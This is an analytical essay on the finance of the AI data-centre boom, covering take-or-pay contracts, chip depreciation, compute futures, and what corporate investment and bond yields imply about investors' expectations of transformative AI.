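Under a take-or-pay contract, a customer pays for the capacity it has reserved whether or not it uses it. CoreWeave, which rents out Nvidia's chips, reported in its 2025 share prospectus that 96% of its 2024 revenue came from committed contracts of this kind. A drop in demand therefore hurts CoreWeave's customers first, as long as they honor their contracts. A company like Microsoft, which alone provided 62% of CoreWeave's 2024 revenue, is much more likely to do so than a start-up that hopes to raise its next round of funding.

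Take-or-pay contracts also let a builder borrow on the basis of a customer's forecast. The lender needs to believe only that the customer will be able to pay, not that AI will keep improving. But those two beliefs are hard to separate if the customer is an AI developer whose revenue depends on AI improving.

A residual-value guarantee covers a different risk, that an asset will be worth less than an agreed amount when its user leaves. In October 2025, Meta and the investment firm Blue Owl announced a $27 billion joint venture to build a data centre campus in Louisiana. Funds managed by Blue Owl own 80% of the venture. Meta's initial lease lasts only four years, with options to extend, but Meta guarantees the campus's value if it leaves within the first 16 years of operation. If the guaranteed value were $20 billion and the campus were worth $13 billion when Meta left, Meta would owe $7 billion,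 subject to a cap.

The short lease lets Meta leave after four years, but the guarantee makes leaving expensive. Meta would be most likely to leave when AI demand was weak, which is also when the campus would be worth least. Meta has therefore committed itself more heavily than the four-year lease alone suggests. Counting the full $27 billion as Meta's loss would be an overestimate, however, because the guarantee is capped and the campus could still earn money.

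### How long a chip earns money

Depreciation spreads the cost of an asset over the years its owner expects to use it. Suppose a company buys chips for $30 billion and they earn $8 billion a year after running costs. Its reported profits depend on how long it expects the chips to last.

| $ billion | Six-year schedule | Three-year schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Depreciation each year | 5 | 10 |
| Reported profit in each of the first three years | 3 | −2 |
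| Total profit if the chips are worthless after three years | −6 | −6 |
| Total profit if they earn $8 billion a year for six years | 18 | 18 |

The depreciation schedule affects when the company reports profits and losses, but not their total. If the company depreciates its chips over six years and they last only three, it reports $9 billion of profit and then has to write off $15 billion at once. Anyone who bought its shares because of the earlier profits will have paid too much.

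In November 2025, Michael Burry, the investor known for betting against American mortgages before the 2008 crash, accused the hyperscalers on X of deliberately overstating the useful life of equipment that Nvidia replaces with newer models every two or three years. He estimated that they would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028 as a result. Nvidia answered in a memo to analysts that its customers depreciate the chips over four to six years based on how long they actually last, and that its A100 chips, released in 2020, were still in heavy use.

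Companies with similar equipment have also reached different conclusions about how long it will stay useful. In early 2025, Meta lengthened the assumed life of its servers to five and a half years, which cut that year's depreciation by an estimated $2.9 billion. At about the same time, Amazon shortened the assumed life of some of its servers from six years to five and cited the pace of AI development as a reason.

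Nvidia is right that old chips keep working, but Burry's argument requires only that their rents fall. If the $30 billion of chips earned $12 billion in the first year and 30% less each year after that, they would earn about $26 billion in three years and $35 billion in six. The owner would get its money back only in the fourth year. Even if every chip ran perfectly for six years, they would earn only about $5 billion more than they cost.

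The evidence from 2026 so far supports longer useful lives for chips. Anthropic was willing to rent a whole Memphis data centre that had opened two years earlier, and customers who are short of capacity will accept older chips. But this only shows how long a chip earns money in a shortage. If demand stopped growing while factories kept delivering newer models, owners would switch off the oldest and least efficient chips first. A company that depreciates its chips over six years is therefore forecasting demand as well as hardware.

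### Betting against the boom

Burry had also bet on his view. His firm disclosed put options on Nvidia and Palantir, a software company whose shares had risen sharply on hopes for AI. A put option is the right to sell a share at a fixed price until a fixed date. News reports valued the Palantir position at $912 million, the value of the shares it covered. Burry said he had paid $9.2 million, or $1.84 a share, for the right to sell at $50 in 2027.

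Burry's options gave him the right to sell Palantir shares at $50 when they were trading at more than three times that price, so the bet would pay off only if the shares fell by more than two-thirds. If they dropped to $25, each option would be worth $25. A roughly 7% chance of that drop was enough for the bet to break even on average, so Burry need not have thought a collapse likely. The most he could lose was what he paid for the options, whereas someone who borrows shares and sells them can lose an unlimited amount if the price keeps rising.

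The best case for betting against AI shares is that the companies paying for AI may have overspent even if it transforms the economy, because newer chips and competition can both reduce the owners' returns. The main weakness of such bets is timing, because an option bought too early expires worthless even if its buyer is eventually right about the business.

### What the telecoms boom left behind

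American telecommunications companies overbuilt on a similar scale in the late 1990s, laying fibre-optic cable for internet traffic that arrived years later than they expected. Wachter and Wachter put the peak of that investment at about 1.5% of American GDP and the 2026 forecast for the five AI builders at 2.4%, although the second figure compares the companies' worldwide spending with American output alone.

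Suppliers helped to pay for that boom too. In 1998 Lucent, a telephone equipment maker, agreed to lend up to $2 billion to Winstar, a young network company, for purchases from Lucent. When Winstar went bankrupt in April 2001, Lucent lost both a customer and much of the money it had lent. Broadcom's position is similar, except that Broadcom pays only after a default and only up to a stated maximum.

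When the telecom boom ended, shareholders and lenders took most of the losses, and later users got cheap capacity. Global Crossing, which had built a worldwide fibre network, filed for bankruptcy in January 2002 with about $12 billion of debt. A Singaporean company then bought control of it for $250 million. The fibre and its ducts lasted for decades, and new equipment at each end let the fibre carry far more traffic.

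An AI data centre has less of this kind of value. In the $200 billion project, the power connection, land and buildings account for at most $65 billion, and the rest, at least $135 billion, goes on equipment that will be outdated within a few years. The parts that last can be useful to someone else. TeraWulf, Cipher and Hut 8, which are developing three of Anthropic's five sites, started out as bitcoin miners, and the power connections they secured for mining are now among their most valuable assets.

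Most of the hyperscalers could cover the loss on a failed data centre with income from advertising, shopping or office software, whereas many of the earlier network builders had large debts and little profit. Lenders to Alphabet are therefore much safer than lenders to Global Crossing were. Smaller cloud companies and developers don't have that protection, and neither do shareholders who paid for growth that doesn't happen.

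### Hedging with compute futures

A company that fears falling chip rental prices could in principle sell part of the risk to someone else. In August 2026, CME Group, which runs large American futures exchanges, announced futures contracts that fix a price today for renting an Nvidia H100 or the newer B200 at a later date. According to CME Group's *Initial Listing of Two (2) Compute Futures Contracts* (2026), each contract would cover 730 hours, or one chip for one month, with monthly contracts up to three years ahead. The two sides would settle in cash.

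Suppose a data centre owner has 10,000 H100s to rent out next June, and June futures trade at $2.50 an hour. The owner sells 10,000 contracts. If the index falls to $1.80, the contracts pay 70 cents for each of 7.3 million hours, or $5.11 million, which makes up for the lower rent. If the index rises to $3.20, the owner pays out $5.11 million and earns that much more in rent. An AI developer that needs to rent chips could take the other side to protect itself against rising rents.

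The protection would be incomplete if the owner's own rent fell further than the index. If the rent fell to $1.40 and the index only to $1.80, the contracts would leave $2.92 million of the loss uncovered. This could easily happen, because the indexes measure only on-demand rentals from smaller cloud companies, as CME Group's *The new currency for the AI economy* explains, and neither index includes Anthropic's TPUs. Rents vary with the chip, the location and the terms, and EconoTimes' *Hyperliquid Policy Center Urges CFTC to Permit AI Compute Futures* (2026) notes that buyers and sellers negotiate many large deals in private.

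Futures on rental prices also pay nothing for chips that go unrented. If half the owner's chips stood idle in June at a rent of $1.80, the owner would lose a further $6.57 million. Three years of contracts would expire before the end of a five-year lease, and long before the end of a ten-year one. And if traders already expected rents to fall, futures for distant months would be priced low, so the owner could lock in only those low rents.

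Supporters such as the trader Don Wilson think even an imperfect hedge would make data centres cheaper to finance (Kutler, 2026). That is plausible, since lenders charge less when income is more predictable. But Wilson has an interest in the outcome, because his firm, DRW, backs Silicon Data, which publishes the indexes.

CME planned to start trading compute futures on 5 October, but in August the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures, asked the public whether compute was ready for futures at all. According to *Great Question. Let's Break It Down* (Larsen, Littman and colleagues, 2026), the CFTC's main worry is that some published prices rely on rates posted by the cloud companies themselves. A provider that had sold futures could cut its posted rate just before settlement and collect on the contracts, without necessarily charging its main customers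 any less.

CME's chief executive, Terry Duffy, objected to the long review because the prediction market Kalshi already offered a similar product (Bautzer, 2026, *CFTC accused of ‘double standards’ on compute futures*). The CFTC did not approve the contracts by the October date and extended its review to 9 November, citing "novel or complex issues". It had received more than 100 responses by late October (Srinivasan, 2026, *CFTC weighs approach to compute derivatives as AI economy expands*). In mid-November, CME's website still described the contracts as awaiting regulatory review. The exchanges Nodal and Architect were also still seeking approval for theirs on 18 November (Srinivasan, 2026, *Compute Desk raises $45m to build clearing infrastructure for compute futures*). For now, a data centre owner who wants protection from falling rents mostly has to persuade a customer to sign a long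 take-or-pay contract.

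## What corporate investment implies about expected progress

Despite the risk of such losses, the five largest builders planned to spend about twice as much in 2026 as in 2025. Many observers conclude that these firms expect rapid AI progress. Sarma and colleagues, for example, count capital investment among the more useful forecasting signals because it reflects "informed bets by actors with skin in the game".

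The argument has three premises:

- Firms invest to increase their own value.
- They keep investing until the last project is only just worth its cost.
- An observer can work out how much a project must earn to be worth its cost.

If investors require a 15% return and AI equipment loses 25% of its value each year, a dollar of equipment must earn 40 cents a year after running costs. A company that buys $100 billion of equipment presumably expects to earn at least $40 billion from it in the first year. The purchase is evidence of expected AI progress only if the company expects those earnings to come from better AI and not, say, from winning a competitor's customers.

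Jessica Wachter, who teaches finance at the Wharton School, and her brother Jonathan, who works at the investment firm Point72, work out what follows if all of this is true. A listener on a conference call asked whether they had simply assumed that firms invest rationally, and Jessica Wachter agreed that they had (The Capitol Forum, *Transcript of Conference Call on AI Investment, Productivity Growth, and the Economics*, 2026).

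### Inferring a productivity jump from spending

In their model, the economy has an AI sector and a sector for everything else. Output in each is

Y = z^(1 − α) × K^α

where K is capital, z is productivity, and α, the share of output that goes to the owners of capital, is one third. Now and then, productivity in the AI sector jumps. Another dollar of capital raises yearly output by α(z/K)^(1 − α), and firms stop investing when this equals the yearly cost of 40 cents. If z suddenly rises 2.7-fold, the extra output goes up to about 77 cents, so firms buy more equipment. Each purchase lowers the return on the next one, which is back at 40 cents once K has also grown 2.7-fold. Desired capital therefore grows by the same factor as productivity, whatever return investors require.

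The five firms spent $155 billion in 2022. If that only replaced equipment that was wearing out at 25% a year, they owned 155/0.25, or $620 billion of it. Their spending from 2024 to 2027 comes to $2,452 billion, including the authors' estimate for 2027. Let J be the jump in productivity. The firms first replace a quarter of the old stock and expand it to 620 × J, then replace a quarter of the larger stock in each of the next three years:

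2,452 = 620 × (0.25 + (J − 1) + 0.75J)

This gives a J of about 2.7. If the jump were any smaller, the last projects would lose money.

The estimate of 2.7 for J assumes that AI capital loses 25% of its value a year. If it loses only 15%, because buildings and power connections outlast chips, the same method gives 2.2. Wachter and Wachter keep 2.7 even in that case, arguing that it describes a real change in productivity, but this is unconvincing because 2.7 was derived from the 25% assumption. If 2027 spending only matched the 2026 forecast, J would be 2.4. The formula also treats firms as if they had expanded all at once in 2024, although most of the spending comes in 2026 and 2027. Adding up the same spending year by year gives a stock of about $2.2 trillion at the end of 2027, or 3.5 times the original.

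A more important assumption, which Wachter and Wachter admit is unrealistic, is that firms do none of this spending in anticipation of later jumps. By their formula, the same capital stock would be optimal after a 1.9-fold jump if firms saw a 50% chance of another equally large one the next year. It would also be optimal if there had been no jump yet and firms saw a 50% chance of a 4.9-fold one. We therefore can't tell from spending data alone whether firms think the big improvement has already happened or are betting that it will.

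### From one jump to 58 points of growth

The AI sector produces about 3.1% of output at the start of the model, so a 2.7-fold jump adds about 5% to GDP (3.1% × 1.7). Wachter and Wachter then allow for further jumps in 2029 and 2030, each with a 50% probability.

| Further jumps | Probability | AI share of output | Extra GDP by 2030 | Yearly AI investment afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 8.0% | 5.4% | $441 billion |
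| One | 50% | 19.0% | 19.7% | $1,186 billion |
| Two | 25% | 38.7% | 58.2% | $3,192 billion |

The GDP figures are cumulative and are in addition to about 19% of ordinary growth. The paper's introduction gives the highest case as about 40 percentage points, but its abstract and results table both give 58.

Wachter and Wachter infer only the first jump from investment and assume the 50% chance, the two-year window and the size of the later jumps. Jessica Wachter described the 50% as a coin flip that stands for "nobody knows". With these probabilities, the average gain is about 26%. If the chance of a jump were 20% a year, the average would be 12%, and the investment data would fit equally well.

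The 58% gain is also much more sensitive than the 5% gain to how much of the five firms' 2022 spending counts as AI investment. The model counts all of it. If only half was for AI and the other half continued unchanged, the AI sector would start at half the size and the implied jump would be about 4.4-fold. The gain from that jump alone would still be about 5%, but two more such jumps would raise the total gain to nearly 130%.

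Even the outcome in the first row would hurt suppliers, because yearly investment would fall by 60% from the 2027 estimate. The firms would have been right about the productivity of what they had already built, but Jessica Wachter expects people would still see this outcome as a disappointment.

### From automation to investment

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) works in the opposite direction, calculating how much the world should invest from assumptions about how much computing power AI needs to automate each share of the world's work. In the model, an imaginary planner divides world output among consumption, ordinary capital, chips and AI research to maximize the value of people's consumption over time. More computing power automates more tasks, which raises output and leaves more to reinvest.

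When Epoch AI released the model in March 2025, it reported that AI investment might exceed 10% of world output, about 50 times the level at the time. With the default settings, the model's planner immediately invests 20% of world output, or nearly $20 trillion a year, which Epoch AI itself called unrealistic. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) gives a figure of $25 trillion, or 24% of world output, for 2025. Workers around the world earn about $50 trillion a year, so automating all of their work even slightly sooner would be worth a huge upfront investment.

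Uncertainty lowers these figures. In one version, the planner thinks there is a 50% chance that AI can never do more than 30% of tasks and a 50% chance that it can eventually do them all. The two possibilities look identical until AI reaches 30%, so the planner must invest before finding out which is true. This version also assumes that investors capture only part of the benefit of their research, which makes little difference by itself. Together, these changes cut initial investment to about 15% of world output, or roughly $16 trillion.

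Actual spending is far lower. *Capital Efficiency, Isolation, Risk, and Ruin in Generative AI Inference Serving Infrastructure* (2026) estimates that about 75% of the five firms' 2026 spending, or at least $525 billion, is for AI. That is about half a percent of world output, one-thirtieth of the level recommended in the cautious version of GATE.

Potlogea and Ho are not sure why the gap is so large, and they take it as some evidence that the world is investing too little. The gap is probably better evidence that the model leaves out something important. The planner counts benefits to everyone, whereas a company counts only what it can charge for. GATE also assumes that software can replace people in every task without needing robots. Investors can also learn as they go. Epoch AI later called the $25 trillion figure dubious and argued that investors will expand perhaps tenfold at a time,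 checking the returns before going further. A company can be very optimistic about AI and still spend a small fraction of the amount that is optimal in GATE.

### Estimates from tasks

Economists who add up the effects of AI task by task usually expect much less growth. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), Daron Acemoglu estimated that within ten years AI would profitably take over tasks worth about 4.6% of output and make them about 14% cheaper. Multiplying the two gives a productivity gain of about 0.7%. Potlogea and Ho put his estimate of AI's boost to American GDP at under 2% over the decade.

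This method has the advantage of not depending on what executives believe, but its accuracy depends on two inputs: the share of tasks AI takes over and how much cheaper it makes them. Acemoglu took his inputs from research on AI systems from 2023 and earlier, which could do far less than the agents of 2026. If AI took over 20% of tasks and made them 30% cheaper, multiplying the two would give 6%, slightly more than the lowest case in Wachter and Wachter's table. Wachter and Wachter note, however, that their results are well above even the more recent task-based estimates.

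Both approaches could also be right at once, because a company's earnings differ from its contribution to GDP. If AI helps Meta sell advertising that would otherwise have gone to a television network, Meta earns a return, but total output may hardly change.

### Whether only general AI could pay for the plans

In *AI CapEx Now Hinges on Deus ex machina*, David Cahn argues that nothing short of AGI could justify the data centres that companies were proposing for the next decade, which totalled 100 or even 250 gigawatts. He compares the probability of AGI implied by spending with the probability implied by scientific reasoning, and thinks the gap between them was growing. Companies were planning to spend more while prominent researchers were moving their AGI forecasts to later dates.

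At $50 billion a gigawatt, 100 gigawatts would cost $5 trillion. If each dollar has to earn 40 cents a year, AI would have to bring in $2 trillion a year after running costs. That is about 20 times the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic in mid-2026, but only 4% of the world's wages. AI might earn that much by being useful in most office jobs, without being able to do everything a person can. At 250 gigawatts, it would have to bring in $5 trillion a year, or 10% of the world's wages, which makes Cahn's claim more plausible. Shorter chip lives would also support his claim. In *The AI Infrastructure Revenue Gap*, Kshirsagar and Chen (2025) cite Bain's estimate that AI firms will be $800 billion a year short of the revenue they need by 2030, and calculate that the gap would exceed $1.5 trillion if chips last one to three years.

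Even if Cahn is right that only AGI would pay for the data centres, investors could fund them without thinking AGI is likely. If $5 trillion of them would be worth $20 trillion with AGI and nothing without it, investors would break even at a 25% chance of AGI. An observer who assumed a payoff of $10 trillion would infer 50% from the same spending. Cahn's scientific evidence is also out of date. He wrote after the release of GPT-5 in August 2025 that progress had tapered off, but capability scores and pretraining have since improved faster than their earlier trends. His comparison is still useful, but much of the spending he had in mind was only planned, and a company can announce 250 gigawatts of capacity without expecting to build it.

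### Racing for the same customers

Firms may be spending mainly to avoid falling behind, as Takshashila Institution's *The AI Investment Cycle* (2026) argues. *The AI investment race* (2026), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, models a market in which the winner takes most of the revenue, and finds that firms in it invest more than the benefits to society justify.

Suppose two firms compete for a market worth $1 trillion, and each firm's chance of winning equals its share of their total spending. Each does best by spending $250 billion, for a total of $500 billion. With five firms, each spends $160 billion, and the total rises to $800 billion. Every firm still expects to make money, since a one-in-five chance of winning is worth $200 billion. All three premises of the argument from investment therefore hold, yet total spending has risen 60% without anyone becoming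 more optimistic about AI.

Wachter and Wachter try to answer this objection by repeating their calculation for each firm separately, as if each expected to be the only survivor. The implied jumps are 2.0 for Amazon, 2.5 for Meta, 3.1 for Alphabet, 3.6 for Microsoft and 6.1 for Oracle. But a sole survivor would also take over its rivals' business. Amazon spent $64 billion of the five firms' $155 billion total in 2022, so it would need about 2.4 times its old capital to serve the whole market even if AI had not improved. That is more than the jump its spending implies, and the same is true of the other four, so the calculation doesn't rule out a race.

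A race to develop AI models need not lead to too much investment overall. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) estimates that when a version of an AI model loses market share, about four-fifths of the loss goes to newer versions from other firms. Despite this competition for customers, the paper concludes that firms invest too little in developing new models. It does not consider whether they are building too many data centres.

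Firms racing each other in AI must believe there is something to win, so their spending suggests they take rapid progress seriously. But they may not think it likely, because a firm that fears a large loss from staying out can justify investing at a lower probability of rapid progress.

### Managers, cash and lenders

Executives may spend heavily on AI because they enjoy running a larger company or want to be remembered for building superintelligence, while shareholders bear most of the losses from their mistakes. If investors thought these motives were the main reason for the spending, share prices should fall whenever a company announces an increase. In February 2026, Amazon's shares closed down 5.5% after it announced its spending plans, but Bisnow reported that Alphabet's announcement a day earlier that it planned to nearly double its spending had not set off a sell-off. In April, Alphabet,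 Meta and Microsoft all raised their spending plans. Meta's shares fell by more than 6% in after-hours trading, Microsoft's hardly moved and Alphabet's rose by almost 7%, according to Fortune (2026).

Shareholders evidently don't regard all AI spending as waste. They seem most doubtful about Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes, so they cannot remove him. This evidence is weak, though, because the companies reported their profits at the same time.

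Jessica Wachter defended the assumption that managers invest sensibly. She said the largest American companies have mostly used their capital well over the past 20 years. Her interviewer, Teddy Downey, replied that Meta had failed at almost everything big that it hadn't bought. Wachter's evidence is also biased, because companies that made bad investments are less likely to be among the largest today.

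Some of the early spending on AI may have come from companies with more cash than good projects. But Apple also had plenty of cash, and *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) finds no comparable increase in its investment. Alphabet and Meta now spend more than their businesses bring in, so spare cash can hardly be the reason. They may be spending close to the most they can afford. *Janus-Faced Technological Progress and the Arms Race in the Education of Humans* (2026) describes a model in which returns rise so steeply with the quality of an AI system that firms invest everything they can, and most of them lose money. If firms are behaving this way, a firm's spending reflects the size of its budget and indicates only the minimum it expects to earn.

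Borrowing can make a poor project attractive to its owner. Suppose a $10 billion data centre will be worth $16 billion if AI progress continues and nothing if it stalls. The project as a whole breaks even at a 62.5% chance of success. If the owner puts in $2 billion and borrows the rest at 10% interest, it gains $5.2 billion or loses $2 billion, so it breaks even at 28%. But the lender, who gets back $8.8 billion or nothing, needs at least a 91% chance of success to break even. The loan therefore requires either a confident lender or a confident guarantor. The economist Servaas Storm, who thinks that $5 trillion of planned data centres will not pay off, warns that heavy borrowing is building up hidden danger on AI firms' balance sheets. The hyperscalers can shift less of the risk than this example suggests, because holders of their ordinary bonds have a claim on the whole company.

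### When the optimism is sincere but wrong

Firms' spending shows what their managers believe, but if managers are too optimistic, it would be a mistake to treat those beliefs as evidence about AI. Wachter and Wachter accept that their method identifies the productivity jump that managers think has happened. If customers prove unwilling to pay for more AI, that jump will not have happened, and the firms will have lost money by betting on it.

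The 2.7 figure could also be too low. Cautious managers may invest less than their forecasts justify, and a firm with market power may hold back capacity to keep prices high.

Investors' optimism can help create the economy they expect. In a model by Caballero (2026), high share prices lead firms to build AI capital, which shifts income towards owners who save much of it. Their saving eventually lowers interest rates, which can sustain the larger capital stock after share prices fall. The investors who paid the high prices may still lose money, so a lasting AI boom would not prove that their forecasts were sound.

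### What would tell the explanations apart

| Explanation for the spending | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|
| High expected returns | Firms spend more after good news about AI or customer demand |
| Fear of losing position | Firms spend more after a rival does, even without other news |
| Managers' ambitions | Shares fall when higher spending is the only news, especially if shareholders can't remove the managers |
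| Spare cash | Spending follows cash flow and slows when a firm has to borrow |
| Losses passed to lenders | Firms put their riskiest projects in separate companies whose lenders have no claim on the parent |
| Overoptimism | Results repeatedly fall short of the forecasts that managers used to approve projects |

Several of these factors probably operate together, in proportions that differ between firms. A total for the whole industry also hides differences between its layers. Wang and Chen (2026), in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, recommend judging chips, cloud services, AI models and applications separately, because companies in one layer can have solid earnings while those in another depend on hype.

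The most useful evidence would be the forecasts that boards saw when they approved each project, with probabilities attached. Companies rarely publish these, but Oracle has come closer than most. In September 2025, it forecast that yearly revenue from its cloud infrastructure would grow from $18 billion in its 2026 financial year to $144 billion in 2030, with the largest yearly increases in 2028 and 2029. By mid-2028, outsiders will be able to compare the $73 billion forecast for that financial year with actual revenue. One miss could be bad luck, but similar misses at several companies would suggest that they had been too optimistic when they invested.

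## What bond and share prices imply about expected progress

Capital spending reflects what a few managers expect, while bond and share prices depend on millions of investors, most of whom have no connection to an AI company. If enough of them expected AI to transform the economy soon, even the interest rate on American government debt should change, though economists disagree about the direction.

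### Why growth and extinction should both raise interest rates

In a January 2023 forum post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that the real interest rate, which is the return on lending after inflation, should rise if people expect AI either to make everyone much richer or to kill everyone. Someone who expects to be much richer in ten years has little reason to save today, because an extra dollar will matter less to her by then, and someone who expects to be dead has even less. When people save less, borrowers have to offer higher rates to attract the money that remains.

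In the usual model, the real interest rate is

r = ρ + γg + δ − ½γ²s²

Here ρ is time preference, or how much people prefer having things sooner, g is the expected yearly growth of consumption, and δ is the yearly chance of extinction. Risk aversion, γ, measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. The last term, in which s is the standard deviation of growth, lowers the rate because people save more when they are unsure about the future.

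If ρ is 1%, γ is 1 and there is no uncertainty or extinction risk, growth of 2% gives an interest rate of 3%. Growth of 30%, the authors' benchmark for transformative AI, gives a rate of 31%. If growth stays at 2% but humanity has a 5% chance of dying out each year, the rate is 8%. Uncertainty about growth, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, lowers each of these rates by half a point. If γ is 2, the same uncertainty lowers the interest rate by 2 points.

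Real rates at the time were far below these levels. The American 30-year rate ended 2022 at 1.6%, and in autumn 2021 Britain had sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond with a rate of −2.4%. Chow and colleagues concluded that either investors thought transformative AI was unlikely in the next 30 to 50 years, or bonds were badly mispriced. They estimated that such a mistake was worth at least $1 trillion in the Treasury market alone, and anyone who recognised it could borrow cheaply or bet on rising rates.

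### Evidence that growth raises rates

*Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), a paper that grew out of the post, compares real interest rates with professional growth forecasts from up to 89 countries. When forecasters raised their estimate of yearly growth over the next decade by one percentage point, the ten-year real rate rose by about half a point on average. The 12 estimates of this effect ranged from 0.2 to 1 point.

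However, changes in expected growth explained at most a tenth of the changes in rates. The main results also leave out surveys in which the growth forecast jumped by more than half a point, while transformative AI would raise it by 28 points. If the average estimate held for a change that large, the real rate would rise by about 15 points instead of 28.

The evidence on extinction is less direct. Chow and colleagues cite research from Malawi, where people saved more after a new AIDS treatment lengthened their lives. They also cite a study in which people who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These studies support the idea that people invest less when they expect to die young, but none of them measures how a threat to everyone would affect interest rates.

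The authors' June 2026 update again finds that medium-term real rates are higher when expected and actual growth are higher, according to the July 2026 revision of Andrews and Farboodi's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025). Earlier researchers, who mostly used short-term rates or other measures of inflation, had found a weak or negative relationship. The update also lists exceptions to the theory. For example, if AI keeps producing new things worth buying, an extra dollar may stay valuable however rich people become, and they will go on saving.

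### What rates have done since 2022

Real rates have risen a good deal. In Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), an interview recorded on 31 March, Halperin put the 30-year real rate at 2.75%, the highest in 20 or 25 years. The ten-year rate, also 1.6% at the end of 2022, reached 2.91% on 2 December 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (2026).

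The bet described in the 2023 post would therefore have paid off, since a rise from 1.6% to 2.75% cuts the price of an inflation-protected bond with a single payment in 30 years by 29%. But the bet could have succeeded for reasons unrelated to AI. Halperin attributes the rise since the pandemic mostly to central banks' fight against inflation, and still thinks that market prices do not imply anything like 30% growth. He adds that AI companies are probably pushing rates up by borrowing so much for data centres. In that case, the rise partly reflects borrowers' optimism and is weak evidence of what lenders expect.

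Other evidence doesn't settle the cause either. Chinn's *Is It Real?* (2026) shows that the increase in ten-year yields between February and September 2026 came mostly from real rates rather than expected inflation. EconoTimes' *Models Point to Rate Expectations Behind Much of Treasury Yield Rise* (2026) reports three models in which higher expected short-term rates explain much of the year's increase, but either faster growth or a stricter central bank could raise those expectations. Haver Analytics reports that the estimated neutral real rate, which neither stimulates nor slows an economy, is above its 2019 level in all eleven advanced economies covered. Greater optimism about AI among investors could explain this international rise, but so could heavy borrowing by governments almost everywhere since 2019.

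### How much probability a low rate leaves room for

A low interest rate is better evidence against near-certainty that AI will soon make money useless than against a modest chance of it. A bond buyer cares only about the futures in which she can use the money. If there is a probability p that money will be useless by the time the bond pays, because everyone is dead or everything is free, the bond is worth 1 − p times as much as it would otherwise be. For a bond that pays in T years, this raises the yearly interest rate by −ln(1 − p)/T.

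| Chance that money is useless when the bond pays | Added to the ten-year rate | Added to the 30-year rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 points | 0.4 points |
| 20% | 2.2 points | 0.7 points |
| 50% | 6.9 points | 2.3 points |

Very fast growth has a similar effect. In the earlier example, a 50% chance that growth immediately and permanently jumps to 30% raises the 30-year rate from 3% to only 5.3%. Plugging the average growth rate of 16% into the formula would give 17%. The actual rate is much lower because an extra dollar is worth so little in the boom that the bond's price depends almost entirely on the scenario in which growth doesn't jump.

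Chow and colleagues wrote that markets were "decisively rejecting" the arrival of transformative AI within ten years. They were right if this means that investors did not think it likely. A 50% chance would have added about 7 points to the ten-year rate, so the rate without AI must have been below −5%. But a 10% chance would have added only about 1 point, and nobody knows the rate without AI to within a point. During 2022 alone, the actual rate rose from below −1% to 1.6%. Even if AI had caused all of the increase since then, that increase would correspond to about a 12% chance of transformative AI within ten years.

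### Bond yields around model releases

The level of interest rates has many causes, so Andrews and Farboodi looked at how rates change when news about AI arrives. They chose 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model, from the one behind ChatGPT to GPT-5.2. They measured bond yields from 30 trading days (about six weeks) before each release to 30 trading days after. A bond's yield is the yearly return to someone who buys it at its current price, so yields fall when prices rise.

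Treasury yields fell around the model releases and were still lower six weeks later. At some maturities, the average fall was more than 10 basis points (a tenth of a percentage point). A fall of that size adds about 2% to the price of a bond with a single payment in 20 years. The decline usually began 10 to 15 trading days before the release, possibly because some outsiders had already tried the model. METR, for example, had access to GPT-4.5 a week before its release.

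Some releases were disappointing, so the paper sorts them by how the median forecast changed on a Metaculus question about when the first general AI system will appear. The forecast moved earlier around 17 of the releases and later around 13. Yields fell significantly only around the 17 releases where the forecast moved earlier. Yields on inflation-protected and corporate bonds followed the same pattern.

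Plenty of other news moved bond prices in those years, so the paper uses three tests to check whether the declines could be a coincidence:

- The random-date test replaces the releases with 5,000 sets of random dates, keeping the number in each year the same, and counts how often these dates show equally large changes.
- The time-shift test keeps the real dates but moves the whole series of yields forwards or backwards by up to 199 trading days. It allows for laboratories timing their releases in response to each other, but has to leave out releases after early July 2025.
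- The ranking test checks whether the releases that moved the Metaculus forecast most towards an earlier date also had the largest falls in yields.

The table shows the probability of a result at least this extreme if releases had no effect, after adjusting for the number of bonds tested.

| Test | 15 trading days either side | 30 trading days either side |
|---|---|---|
| Random dates, all releases | 4% | 13% |
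| Time shift, all releases | 8% | 15% |
| Random dates, 17 "faster" releases | 0.7% | 4% |
| Time shift, "faster" releases | 3% | 12% |
| Ranking, all releases | 0.3% | 44% |

The results for the longer window are weaker, which is not surprising because every trading day of 2025 was within 30 trading days of a release, leaving no ordinary days that year for comparison. The declines remained after the authors controlled for economic surprises, market volatility and the tone of the news. They also remained when any one release was left out, but leaving out two or three could make them statistically insignificant. The connection is probably real, but the evidence for it comes from only 17 events.

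It is not entirely clear what the fall in bond yields around new AI model releases implies about investors' beliefs. Marginal Revolution's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) answered "No" and quoted the abstract of an earlier version of the paper, in which falling yields implied lower expected growth or a lower chance of an extreme outcome. The paper's 2026 version concludes that investors do take transformative AI seriously, because otherwise a new model would hardly move the price of government bonds.

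### Why yields fell when the theory predicts a rise

Andrews and Farboodi first interpret the declines with a version of the simple theory. They use inflation-protected bonds to infer interest rates more than ten years ahead, when AI would have had time to affect growth. The average release lowered these rates by 0.098 percentage points relative to other dates. If lower expected growth was the only cause and γ is 2, investors cut their forecast of yearly consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points. If growth expectations did not change, investors lowered their estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 percentage points. An extreme outcome is either extinction or such abundance that money no longer matters.

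Both readings are hard to accept. Yields fell most when forecasters predicted that general AI would arrive sooner, which should, if anything, raise the chance of both extremes, although a model that seems safer than people feared could make extinction look less likely. It would also be odd for investors to expect slower growth after seeing surprisingly good AI.

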